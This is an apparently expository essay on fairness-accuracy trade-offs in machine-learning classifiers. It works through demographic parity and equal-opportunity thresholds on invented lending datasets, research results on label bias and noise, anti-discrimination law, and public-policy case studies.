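Zeng and colleagues give the correct DP formula in their general theorem, with 2π_a in the denominator, but a corollary just after it prints π_a. Sakata and Fukuchi also have 2π_a, as do Denis and colleagues. In Dataset A, using π_a would double the shift to 0.2, and a rule meant to achieve parity would put group 0 ahead by 0.25.

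### When the best rule prefers lower scores

Accuracy and approval rates capture only some of a decision's effects. For example, a loan that ends in default may leave the borrower worse off than no loan. Wilms and Heitz prove that group-specific thresholds remain optimal in a much broader setting. The decision-maker can attach any values to the four combinations of decision and outcome, as long as the right decision is worth more than the wrong one for each outcome. The people affected can attach any values to the same four combinations, without this restriction. The fairness score can be any single number computed from the groups' average benefits, such as the difference between them or the benefit of the worse-off group. Those averages can cover everyone in a group, or only people with a particular outcome or decision.

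Wilms and Heitz use a swapping argument. They show that if a rule does not use a threshold in some group, changing its decisions at two score levels can always make the decision-maker better off while keeping the group's average benefit the same. The fairness score depends only on the average benefits, so it does not change either. The original rule was therefore not on the frontier.

However, the best rule sometimes accepts people *below* a certain score and rejects those above it, making the threshold a ceiling rather than a floor. When the average covers everyone in a group, this can happen only if approval is expected to help people at some scores and harm them at others. DP counts every approval as the same benefit whatever happens next, so its optimal thresholds are always floors. Optimal thresholds are also always floors under EOP, which counts approvals only among people who would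 repay.

One of Wilms and Heitz's examples could describe a medical treatment that saves sick patients but has severe side effects for healthy ones. The decision-maker gains 1 from treating someone who is sick and loses 0.5 from treating someone who is healthy, so without a fairness requirement it is best to treat everyone whose probability of being sick is above 1/3. A treated patient gains 1 if sick and loses 1 if healthy, so the expected benefit to the patient is positive only when that probability is above 1/2. The average probability of being sick is 0.45 in group 0 and 0.625 in group 1. The fairness score is the difference between the groups' average patient benefit, which is higher in group 1 before any fairness requirement is imposed.

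The optimal rules narrow this gap partly by making group 1 worse off. At first they lower group 1's threshold, treating more patients whom the treatment will probably harm. At a gap of 0.18 they treat everyone in group 1. To narrow the gap further, they must withhold treatment from some of that group, and they start with the patients most likely to be sick, because the decision-maker then loses least per unit of benefit removed. When a patient who is certainly sick is turned away, the decision-maker loses 1 and the group's total benefit falls by 1. When a patient with a probability of 0.75 is turned away, the decision-maker loses 0.625 but the total falls by only 0.5, a loss of 1.25 per unit of benefit removed. Most of the frontier in this example consists of rules that withhold treatment in this way. At a gap of zero, the best rule with a ceiling leaves the decision-maker significantly better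 off than the best rule with two floors.

Ceilings can also arise when the criterion is equal *positive predictive value*, the share of approved people who turn out to be positives. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a decision-maker may do best by rejecting the smaller group's strongest candidates in order to keep the larger group's. *Cherry on the Cake* (2024) uses the mathematics of cake division to show that honest optimisation often forces a decision-maker to pass over the better candidates in a group to satisfy a fairness metric, though people often assume that only someone acting in bad faith would do so. A rule's place on the frontier therefore doesn't prove that the rule is acceptable. In the medical example, the fault lies in a fairness score that rates harming one group as highly as helping the other.

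The theorem by Wilms and Heitz covers only one fairness score at a time, which excludes EO. It also assumes the decision-maker can choose each group's rule independently.

### Models that cannot reach the curve

The derivation assumes that the decision-maker knows each person's η. A real model only estimates it, and even a model that achieves the highest possible accuracy without a fairness requirement can be far from the rest of the curve. Suppose that in Dataset A the bank's model outputs only whether each applicant's score is above or below 1/2. Its accuracy is 0.7125, the highest possible. But the bank cannot tell who is borderline, so to reach parity it has to decline group 1 applicants at random from those above 1/2 and approve group 0 applicants at random from those below. Each switch now loses 0.5 of a correct decision on average, and parity lowers accuracy by 6.25 points instead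 of 1.25.

Wilms and Heitz found another kind of shortfall on the Adult census data. They compared thresholds on a logistic regression with an algorithm by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente that trains for both accuracy and a small DP gap. Neither model used the sensitive attribute as a feature, but Wilms and Heitz used it to set the thresholds. The thresholds gave a clearly better curve, even at the most accurate end, where both groups should have the same threshold of 1/2 and knowing the group doesn't help. Liu and Vicente's algorithm lost accuracy because it switched from declining to approving gradually as the score rose, instead of all at once. The better curve was still only an estimate, because it relied on the scores of a logistic regression.

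Finding where the frontier lies takes less information than building a classifier that reaches it. The calculation for Dataset A used only two distributions of scores and no features. Wilms and Heitz argue that such distributions are much easier to estimate than each individual's score, and Sharma and colleagues estimate the curve from scores and group labels alone.

### Laws against separate thresholds

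In Dataset A, parity means that an applicant with a score of 0.5 gets a loan if they are in group 0 but not if they are in group 1. A US lender could hardly do this openly if the groups were defined by race or sex. Under a rule published by the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, a creditor "shall not take a prohibited basis into account" when evaluating creditworthiness. An exception allows lenders in special purpose credit programs to check whether an applicant has a characteristic that the program requires. In employment, the U.S. Code (2011) makes it unlawful to "use different cutoff scores" on job-related tests according to race, color, religion, sex or national origin. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) restricts its method to one threshold for everybody for this reason.

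The derivation still works for group-blind rules, but the threshold then depends on how likely the person is to belong to group 1. In the version by Zeng and colleagues, the DP rule approves when

η(x) > 1/2 + λ · (P(A = 1 | X = x) − π_1)/(2π_1π_0)

so the threshold rises for anyone whose features suggest group 1 more than average. Suppose the lender in Dataset A sees only the score. Between 0.2 and 0.8 the score says nothing about the group, and the threshold stays at 1/2. Everyone above 0.8 is in group 1 and everyone below 0.2 is in group 0, so these are the only people through whom the lender can narrow the gap. To reach parity it has to decline everyone with a score between 0.8 and 0.9 and approve everyone between 0.1 and 0.2. Accuracy falls to 0.625, a loss of 8.75 points, seven times as much as with group-specific thresholds. The first steps are no longer nearly free either, since halving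 the gap already costs 4.1 points.

A lender whose other features reveal the group could do better, but its legal position is less clear. Wilms and Heitz found that, at a DP gap of 0.05, Liu and Vicente's algorithm had in effect given the two groups different thresholds without access to the sensitive attribute. They ask whether such a system should count as discriminatory if openly using separate thresholds does. The CFPB's official interpretation permits facially neutral criteria unless they act as proxies for protected characteristics and someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A lender that trains a model to narrow the gap between two groups does so on purpose, and it is uncertain whether the interpretation would permit that model.

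## Why different data give differently shaped curves

In Dataset A, the invented population with evenly spread scores, demographic parity (DP) lowers accuracy by 1.25 points. Dataset B is another invented population with similar summary statistics, but every score in it is either 0.1 or 0.9. Its two groups are equal in size, with base rates of 0.4 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1. A threshold of 1/2 approves 37.5% of group 0 and 62.5% of group 1, so the DP gap is 0.25, as in Dataset A.

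The most accurate rule approves everyone with a score of 0.9 and is right about 90% of people in each group. To close the gap, a lender has to change the decisions on 25% of one group, or divide the same number of changes between the two. Either way, that is 12.5% of the population, and each change loses |2η − 1| = 0.8 of a correct decision on average. Accuracy falls by 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10, from 0.90 to 0.80, which is eight times the loss in Dataset A. Every change costs the same, so the curve is a straight line:

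acc*(δ) = 0.80 + 0.4δ for δ up to 0.25

The contrast is even greater for small reductions. Narrowing the gap from 0.25 to 0.20 lowers accuracy by 0.05 points in Dataset A and by 2 points in Dataset B.

Satisfying EOP lowers accuracy less than satisfying DP in Dataset B. The true positive rates are 0.938 in group 1 and 0.844 in group 0, a gap of 0.094. The lender can close it by randomly declining one in ten group 1 applicants with a score of 0.9, which lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. Approving more group 0 applicants instead would lower accuracy far more, because only a tenth of the applicants with a score of 0.1 would repay. Dataset A starts with a wider EOP gap, 0.172, but closing it lowers accuracy by only about 0.6 points.

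The table adds a lender with the same base rates who can foresee every repayment.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 0.713 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| DP gap at that accuracy | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| Highest accuracy with no DP gap | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| EOP gap at highest accuracy | 0.172 | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Highest accuracy with no EOP gap | 0.707 | 0.875 | 1.000 |

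A lender can lose a lot of accuracy and still end up in a good position. In Dataset B, the lender can reach parity at an accuracy of 0.80, which no rule in Dataset A can reach even with no limit on the gap. A lender with good predictions has more accuracy to lose. Under EOP, the loss is small when predictions are poor, larger when they are as good as in Dataset B, and zero when they are perfect.

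### How many people are close calls

The same number of people change places in both datasets, 12.5% of the population, but in Dataset B the lender is far surer about each of them. Sakata and Fukuchi prove a general version of this. Take any rule that gives each group a score threshold, and compare its thresholds at a permitted gap of δ with those at a gap of zero. Then

acc(δ) = acc(0) + E[|2η − 1| · 1(η lies between the two thresholds)]

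where 1(...) is 1 for people who meet the condition and 0 for everyone else. In Dataset A, the people between the thresholds have an average |2η − 1| of 0.1. In Dataset B a lottery has to stand in for a moving threshold, because everyone in a group who might change has the same score, but the weight of 0.8 per person enters the sum in the same way.

For scores that vary smoothly, the loss depends on how many people are near 1/2. Suppose the density of scores there is g₀ in group 0 and g₁ in group 1. The DP formula moves group a's threshold by λ/(2π_a). Adding up the resulting changes in approval rates and in accuracy, and eliminating λ, gives the loss from narrowing the gap by r:

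accuracy lost = r² / (g₀/π₀ + g₁/π₁)

This formula holds as long as the densities stay constant over the range that the thresholds cross. In Dataset A it gives a loss of 0.25² / (2.5 + 2.5) = 0.0125. Twice as many people near 1/2 would halve the loss. Because the loss grows with the square of the reduction, a tenth of the full reduction causes only a hundredth of the full loss. If nobody is near 1/2, as in Dataset B, the formula does not apply and even the first reduction causes a large loss for its size.

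Sakata and Fukuchi consider the curve starting from parity. They call a trade-off efficient if relaxing the limit on the gap quickly restores accuracy, which happens when scores cluster near the thresholds of the *fairest* rule rather than near 1/2. Dataset B is the extreme case because everyone's score is at one of those thresholds, 0.1 or 0.9. Starting from parity, a lender who allows a gap of one percentage point gains 0.4 points of accuracy in Dataset B and about 0.1 in Dataset A. The clustering that makes Dataset B efficient in their sense is also the reason parity lowers accuracy so much there.

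Real datasets can behave more like Dataset A. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) reports a steep "knee" in the curve for the Bank dataset, where reducing the equalized-odds violation lowers utility only slightly at first but much more as the violation approaches zero.

### Different base rates

People often explain the trade-off by pointing to base rates. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, turned this into a bound that holds for every classifier:

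error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ difference in base rates − DP gap

A group's approval rate can differ from its base rate only if the classifier makes mistakes, so the group's error rate is at least as large as that difference. If the base rates are 0.4 and 0.6, no single approval rate can match both, and a classifier that approves half of each group must be wrong about at least 10% of each. In general, the two groups' error rates plus the DP gap must add up to at least the difference between the base rates.

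At parity the bound is 0.2 for both datasets, but the actual sum of errors is 0.6 in Dataset A and 0.4 in Dataset B. Only the lender with perfect foresight reaches 0.2. The bound also doesn't measure how much accuracy a lender loses by adopting a fair rule, because it only limits how accurate that rule can be. With groups of equal size, that limit is 0.90, and neither dataset exceeds it even before parity is required. The bound therefore doesn't rule out reaching parity in either dataset without losing accuracy.

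Base rates still matter because the average score in a group equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different score distributions. But demographic parity depends only on the share of each group above the threshold. If everyone in group 0 had a score of 0.6 and everyone in group 1 had a score of 0.8, the most accurate rule would approve everyone, so there would be no gap between the groups and no trade-off.

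Zhao and Gordon's own experiment shows how far error can exceed the bound. In their version of the Adult census data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, a difference of 0.197. They trained a neural network against a second network, which was trained to predict gender from the first one's internal features. A moderate penalty cut the DP gap from 0.189 to 0.032 and raised the overall error from 15.7% to 16.6%. With a penalty ten times as strong, the gap was 0.028 and the error 20.1%. These results are consistent with their theory, as they say, but the bound rose by only 0.004 between the last two models. The base rates did not require the extra 3.5 points of error, which more likely arose because the stronger penalty produced a worse model.

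### When the label and the group go together

Half of Dataset B's population has a score of 0.9. Suppose we kept the scores but changed who belongs to each group. If group membership were independent of the score, half of each group would score 0.9, and the most accurate rule would have no DP gap. If everyone with a score of 0.9 were in group 1, that rule's gap would be 1, and closing it would lower accuracy by 40 points, to 0.50. In Dataset B itself, 62.5% of the people with a score of 0.9 are in group 1, and closing the gap lowers accuracy by 10 points.

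Menon and Williamson describe this as the alignment between two probabilities, the score η(x) and the probability η̄(x) that a person with features x belongs to group 1. If the two disagree enough about who is above and below their thresholds, the most accurate rule is already fair and a fairness constraint changes nothing. If they agree, the constraint forces some decisions to flip. Each flip lowers the probability of a correct decision by |2η − 1|, as before. For DP, when both kinds of mistake count equally, a decision flips if η − 1/2 and η − 1/2 − λ(η̄ − π₁) have opposite signs. The decisions that flip are for people whose features suggest repayment only weakly but point strongly to group 1, or suggest default only weakly but point strongly to group 0.

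Menon and Williamson also drew the frontier for a simple family of examples. A feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the label is 1 when x is above 0, and a person belongs to group 1 when x is above a cut-off t. As t rises from 0, label and group match for fewer people, and the classifier can meet a stricter fairness requirement without losing accuracy. Once the requirement is strict enough to reduce accuracy, the frontier is a straight line. It becomes curved when they make the probability of label 1 rise gradually with x instead of jumping at 0, so that the labels of people near 0 are uncertain. This is the same contrast as between Datasets B and A.

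Alignment matters most for a group-blind lender. In Dataset B, a lender who sees only the score can treat the two groups alike only by treating both scores alike, which lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points, to 0.50. A lender who can use group membership loses 10 points.

### Group sizes

In Dataset A, an 80/20 split between the groups reduces the accuracy loss at parity from 1.25 points to 0.8, because the threshold formula moves the smaller group's threshold further. Sharma and colleagues also give this formula.

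The effect is stronger in Dataset B, where every changed decision lowers accuracy by the same amount, so the lender loses the least accuracy by changing decisions only in the smaller group. With the same 80/20 split, the lender approves an additional quarter of group 0, and overall accuracy falls by 4 points instead of 10.

Overall accuracy falls only slightly because group 0 is small, but accuracy within group 0 falls from 0.90 to 0.70, while group 1 stays at 0.90. Zhao and Gordon make the same point about their bound, which weights both groups' errors equally regardless of group size. In Dataset B, the two groups' error rates at parity sum to 0.4 with either split.

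### Features that predict worse for one group

For example, a lender might have two groups of applicants, each with a base rate of 0.6. The lender has good records on group 0, where two thirds of people have a score of 0.9 and the rest a score of 0. Its records on group 1 are useless, so everyone there has a score of 0.6. The most accurate rule approves all of group 1 and two thirds of group 0. The DP gap is therefore 0.33, even though Zhao and Gordon's bound is zero. If the groups are equal in size, closing the gap by declining a third of group 1 at random lowers accuracy by 3.3 points. Enforcing EOP does not reduce accuracy, because the rule already approves everyone who would repay.

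Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, worked out how to tell this problem apart from faults in the model. They start with a group's average error over many possible training sets and split it into three parts:

error in group a = noise_a + bias_a + variance_a

*Noise* is the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the available features. *Bias* is what the model adds even in its typical prediction, the one that most training sets lead to, usually because the model class is too rigid. *Variance* comes from the luck of the particular training set. The gap between the groups is then

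gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

The error can be the overall error rate, the false positive rate or the false negative rate. Since the false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate, the formula covers EOP and EO. It does not cover DP, which compares approval rates rather than error rates.

The EOP gap of 0.094 in Dataset B comes entirely from noise, because the lender knows every score exactly. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can have a zero expected gap unless it is given more information or has more bias or variance than the most accurate rule. In their terms, a lottery adds variance to one group until the groups' errors match. They object to this in medicine, where it would mean deliberately making predictions worse for some patients.

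Each part has a different remedy: new features for noise, a more flexible model for bias, and more training records for variance. On the Adult data, the false negative gap between men and women fell by 40% when Chen and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000. A developer who had stopped at 1,000 and imposed a fairness constraint would have given up accuracy to reduce a gap that more data could partly close without that loss. Chen and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave a false negative gap of about 0.04 and a false positive gap of about 0.08.

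How much of that remainder is noise is unclear. One method put the lowest possible error between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. Another put it at no more than 4% for men and 2.7% for women. The two cannot both be right, so the amount of noise is uncertain by a factor of several, even in this much-studied dataset.

Chen and colleagues learned more by examining smaller groups. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other jobs, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. They suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

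In a second study, a model predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, but the model's error rates for the two groups were very different. Among cancer patients, its error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Differences in base rates would not have predicted this pattern.

### Limits of the data and limits of the model

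More training records help a developer get closer to a frontier but cannot move it. A more flexible model class cannot move the Bayes-optimal frontier, which changes only if the population changes or the lender records different information about it.

Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, based their terms on this distinction. *Aleatoric discrimination*, which includes the effect of noise, is the part that the data distribution imposes on every classifier. They measure it by the best accuracy that any classifier can reach within a given fairness limit. *Epistemic discrimination*, which includes the effects of bias and variance, comes from choices made in developing the model. They measure it by how far a trained classifier falls short of that best accuracy.

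Wang and colleagues estimate the best possible accuracy without searching through classifiers. With two groups and two labels, accuracy and all the usual fairness gaps depend on just eight numbers, the probability of each prediction for each combination of group and label. Finding the best eight numbers is easy, but most sets of eight are impossible to achieve with the available features. If the features carried no information about label or group, for example, a classifier would have to approve all four combinations of group and label at the same rate. When Wang and colleagues ignored this restriction, their estimate of the best accuracy was close to 100% at every fairness limit. They therefore used a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, on when one source of information is more useful than another, to derive conditions that rule out the impossible sets. Their algorithm finds a solution,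 adds the condition that the solution violates most, and solves again. If estimation error is small, the result is at least as high as the true best accuracy. Trained models can't exceed the true best, so if their accuracy is close to the algorithm's result, the true best lies in a narrow range between the two.

On Adult and COMPAS, two existing methods came near the upper bound for equalized odds. One trains a model under a fairness constraint, and the other adjusts a trained model's outputs. Wang and colleagues concluded that developing more methods for such datasets brings diminishing returns. Their result supports a narrower conclusion than it might seem to, because they trained on the entire dataset and drew their test data from it too. This removed sampling error, which is a large part of the difficulty with small datasets. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025), for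 instance, found erratic trade-offs on the German Credit dataset and attributed them to its size of only 1,000 people.

Wang and colleagues then erased each feature with a probability of 10% for one group (men in Adult, white defendants in COMPAS) and of 10%, 50% or 70% for the other (women and African-American defendants). They filled each blank with that feature's most common value. As they erased more of the second group's data, the best achievable accuracy fell, and so did the accuracy of a leading fairness method. Equalized odds lowers accuracy further, because a classifier that can no longer predict well for one group has to predict less well for the other to match its error rates.

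The people in this experiment had not changed, so aleatoric discrimination is inherent in the *recorded* data, and better record-keeping can reduce it. Chen and colleagues similarly describe noise as the effect of unmeasured variables. New information can never worsen the Bayes-optimal frontier, since a classifier can ignore it. But it can widen the accuracy gap between the best unconstrained rule and the best fair one, as the comparison between Dataset B and Dataset A shows.

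### One limit for every dataset

A regulator might require every lender to keep the gap below 10 percentage points. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy lenders would lose under several versions of such a rule. The "four-fifths" version requires the lower approval rate to be at least 80% of the higher one.

| Rule | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| DP gap of at most 0.10, group-aware | 0.5 | 6.0 |
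| DP gap of at most 0.10, lender sees only the score | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| Four-fifths ratio of approval rates, group-aware | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| EOP gap of at most 0.10, group-aware | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The lender in Dataset B loses over ten times as much as the lender in Dataset A under the first rule, but loses nothing under the last. A regulator who knew only the base rates and the starting DP gap could not have predicted either result.

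Taufiq and colleagues argue against "one-size-fits-all fairness mandates" because the trade-off between accuracy and fairness depends on the dataset. They imagine two sets of crime records, one from a community where crime rates are the same across racial groups and one where history has made them unequal. Ignoring race would reduce accuracy more in the second, so they consider it impractical to require a fairness violation below 10% in both as well as a minimum accuracy. They propose working out a range of "permissible" violations at each level of accuracy for each dataset.

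The word "permissible" is too strong. The curve shows which gaps a lender can achieve, but even the smallest achievable gap can be unacceptable. Legal and moral standards often don't depend on how hard they are to meet. For example, the US guidelines on employee selection, as quoted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), use the same ratio for every employer. Under these guidelines, federal agencies would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as "evidence of adverse impact", whatever the employer's data look like.

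The law considers circumstances at a later stage. As its title suggests, the same paper objects to equating the four-fifths rule with disparate impact, the legal concept of a neutral policy that harms one group more than others. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains that an employer may justify such a disparity by showing business necessity. Its example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 US case about a company that required a high school diploma. The resulting disparity would have been legal if the company had shown that the diploma was necessary for success in the job. So the trigger is the same for everyone, and the facts of the case are considered when the employer tries to justify the disparity. A trade-off curve would be more useful as evidence for that justification than for setting the trigger.

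The data may also contribute to the unfairness, which is a moral reason not to let the fairness standard depend on them. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) bases its test for discrimination on the underlying quality that a decision is supposed to depend on, not on the recorded data. If the records understate one group's ability to repay, the curve overstates how much accuracy a lender must give up to treat that group equally. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, erasing more data for women or African-American defendants increased the smallest possible gap at a demanding level of accuracy. If the standard were relaxed whenever the curve was unfavourable, a lender with such records would be allowed a larger gap because it knew less about the people it was treating worse.

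Taufiq and colleagues are right that a fixed limit on the gap can be incompatible with a fixed minimum accuracy. In Dataset B, a lender who needs an accuracy of 0.85 cannot get the DP gap below 0.125. The lender could relax the limit, accept a lower accuracy, collect better information about applicants, or stop using a classifier for these decisions. The curve gives no reason to prefer relaxing the limit to the other options.

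## Deciding which labels and which population the curve describes

The lenders in Datasets A and B knew every applicant's true chance of repaying. Real developers have only recorded labels, and they calculate accuracy by comparing a classifier's predictions with those labels. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, call this "label alignment". If the labels are wrong for some people, a classifier that repeats the errors has higher measured accuracy than one that avoids them, which shifts the curve.

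Suppose an employer wants to predict who will do a job well and trains a classifier on managers' ratings of past staff. The two groups are equal in size, half of each group does the job well, and an aptitude test identifies those people perfectly. The managers' ratings are correct except that they rate 60% of the good workers in group 0 as poor. Of every 100 people in group 0, 50 pass the test, and managers rate 20 of them as good and 30 as poor. The rule that best matches the ratings therefore hires nobody from group 0. It agrees with the ratings for all of group 1 and 80% of group 0, so its accuracy is 0.90. A rule that hires everyone who passes the test agrees with the ratings for all of group 1 and 70% of group 0, so its accuracy is 0.85.

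| Rule | DP gap | Accuracy on managers' ratings | Accuracy on actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire those who pass, in group 1 only | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Hire everyone who passes | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Closing the gap lowers accuracy by 5 points when measured against the ratings but raises it by 25 points when measured against actual performance. On the frontier for the ratings, the smallest possible gap rises from zero at an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.50 at 0.90. On the frontier for actual performance, it stays at zero up to an accuracy of 1.00.

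Errors in the labels can also distort the measured fairness violation. DP compares only hiring rates, so it does not depend on the labels, but EOP and EO do. Of the 80 people in group 0 whom managers rated as poor, 30 pass the test. Hiring everyone who passes therefore gives group 0 a false positive rate of 0.375 on the ratings, compared with zero in group 1, so this perfect rule appears to have an EO violation of 0.375.

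The employer cannot tell from the ratings which column of the table is correct. The same data could come from a workplace where the managers are always right but the test is a poor guide in group 0, where only 40% of those who pass do well. In that workplace, closing the gap would really lower accuracy by 5 points. To tell the two workplaces apart, the employer needs other evidence, such as a measure of output that does not depend on the managers' judgment.

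### When a fairness constraint raises accuracy

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, produced this kind of reversal in experiments. They took the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, treated the recorded reoffending as the truth, and added errors that disadvantaged one group. They also selected test data in which both groups had the same true rate of reoffending. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate when measured against the faulty labels, but against the original labels they were more accurate than a classifier trained without regard to fairness, and their lead grew with the number of added errors.

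This result was not guaranteed, since a classifier that guesses at random is also fair, but it depended on the assumption that the true labels satisfy demographic parity. When Wick and colleagues dropped that assumption, enforcing parity lowered accuracy even on the true labels when label errors were rare, and raised it only when errors were common enough. The researchers leave practitioners to judge which case applies.

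Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved conditions under which a developer who sees only faulty labels can still find the best rule. The developer considers the rules that satisfy EOP on the faulty data and chooses the one that is most accurate on that data. In the employer's case, EOP requires hiring well-rated people at the same rate in both groups, so the employer must hire those who pass in both groups or in neither. Measured against the ratings, hiring them gains one correct prediction per person in group 1 and loses 0.2 per person in group 0. The gain is larger, so the employer hires everyone who passes, which is the best rule on actual performance.

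To state the condition in general, let ν be the share of group 0's positives that the records show as negative, and π₀ group 0's share of the population. Let ε be the share of each group about which even the best rule is wrong. If the records have no other fault, the method finds the best rule when

1 − 2ε > 2π₀ν(1 − ε)

The employer's figures satisfy the condition, since 1 > 0.6. It would fail if group 0 made up more than five sixths of the population, or if the groups stayed equal in size and even the best rule was wrong about more than 29% of people. In either case, the most accurate EOP rule on the ratings would hire nobody.

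Blum and Stangl also allow for people who are missing from the records. If each true positive in group 0 stays in the data with probability β₊ and each true negative with probability β₋, there are two conditions:

(1 − π₀)(1 − 2ε) + π₀[(1 − ε)β₊(1 − 2ν) − εβ₋] > 0

(1 − π₀)(1 − 2ε) + π₀[(1 − ε)β₋ − εβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

If the first condition fails, the best EOP rule on the faulty data approves nobody, and if the second fails, it approves everybody. Both conditions hold for any amount of this bias if group 0 is at most a quarter of the population and ε is below a third.

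The proof assumes that the two groups have equal true base rates, and that the best rule approves the same share of each group and is equally accurate on both. It also assumes unlimited data and that group 0's positives are mislabeled at random. If managers underrated only the good workers who came from certain schools, for example, the theorem would not apply.

Other fairness criteria can do worse. Under EO, the employer would have to match the false positive rate of 0.375 that the ratings wrongly show for group 0. The most accurate way is to hire everyone who passes, plus 37.5% of the people in group 1 who fail, which lowers true accuracy from 1.00 to 0.91. DP fails when people are missing from the data. In an example by Blum and Stangl, half of group 0's positives have dropped out, so a perfect rule approves a third of the remaining group 0 and half of group 1, which violates DP. DP does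 lead to the perfect rule in the employer's case, so Blum and Stangl's claim that it is also inadequate against mislabelling is too strong.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derived conditions for DP too. With mislabelling alone, these reduce to the same inequality as for EOP. Their proofs also make it easier to see why recovery is possible. In this model of bias, the faulty data change the scores in group 0 but not the order of people within the group. The employer's ratings, for instance, turn scores of 0 and 1 into 0 and 0.4. The right people still rank highest but fall below a threshold of 1/2. A fairness constraint lowers the threshold for group 0, and recovery succeeds if the new threshold is between 0 and 0.4.

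That argument works well when scores fall into two separate clusters, but not when many people are close to the threshold. Sharma and Deshpande extend the result to other populations by letting the classifier abstain on borderline cases, provided that the best abstaining rule satisfies EOP on the remaining cases. They also extend it to any model class whose most accurate rule is fair and does not change when the scores change slightly. Every version of the result requires the target to be fair already, and Sharma and Deshpande call their models of bias "simplistic".

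A developer could reweight the training examples instead, so that positives are equally common in both groups. Blum and Stangl prove that this corrects either missing positives or mislabelled ones, but not always a combination of faults. Suppose group 0 has 20 positives and 60 negatives. If 10 of the positives are mislabelled and 40 of the negatives are missing, the records contain 10 positives among 40 people, which is still a quarter. Reweighting changes nothing, although half of the true positives are labelled negative. *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examines the experiments by Wick and colleagues, however, finds that reweighting corrects for a skewed sample but not for biased labels.

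Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that the labels are correct and the features are at fault. They prove that even when EOP lowers accuracy on the given data, the fair rule is also the most accurate on some "ideal" population. In their example, exam scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the other. The most accurate pass marks are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other, and 2.3% and 6.7% of qualified people fail, respectively. Lowering the second pass mark to 2 satisfies EOP but raises that group's error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%. In the ideal population, the group's unqualified members average 0 instead of 1, so a pass mark of 2 is the most accurate for both groups.

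This supports the "no trade-off" view less than it seems to. For any classifier, one can imagine a population whose labels match its predictions exactly, so the existence of a favourable population is little evidence about the real one. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal population is not unique, and suggest choosing the one closest to the data. In their example, that population differs from the data only in that unqualified people in the disadvantaged group do worse on the exam, which is hard to see as correcting an injustice. Blum and Stangl's result is more useful because it concerns a specific fault in the records that a developer can look for.

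### Small trade-offs in public programmes

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found almost no trade-off using the labels as recorded. They studied four programmes that can help only a limited number of cases, k. Three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from a crowdfunding site for schools.

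| Outcome to predict | Cases in the data | Share with the outcome | Places (k) | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jail booking within a year, Johnson County, Kansas | 61,192 | 12% | 500 | Race |
| Housing violation, San Jose | 4,593 | 43% | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| Student dropout, El Salvador | 801,242 | 25% | 10,000 | Age relative to grade |
| Classroom project left unfunded, US | 210,310 | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty |

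They measured accuracy by *precision* among the top k, the share of the k selected cases that went on to have the outcome. For fairness they compared groups' true positive rates, as EOP does, but as a ratio. They set a separate threshold for each group using cases from one year or season, then tested the thresholds on later cases. Before this adjustment, the favoured group's true positive rate was at least 50% higher in every programme. The adjustment greatly improved fairness and changed precision by less than one percentage point in all four programmes. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant. With only 5 to 10 test periods per programme, small losses could have gone undetected, but a loss of several points would be hard to reconcile with the results.

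Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that when a programme has few places, its cut-off is high and many of the people just above and below it have the outcome, so a small change in the thresholds is enough to equalise the rates. The second is that the models may have predicted about equally well for each group. The researchers expected larger trade-offs in programmes with more places, but when they varied k in the jail data, precision was essentially the same with and without the adjustment.

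The shape of the frontier is a further reason. With k fixed, a programme narrows the gap by replacing the lowest-ranked selected person in one group with the highest-ranked unselected person in the other. At first these two people have almost the same score, so the swap loses almost nothing, as with the first changes in Dataset A.

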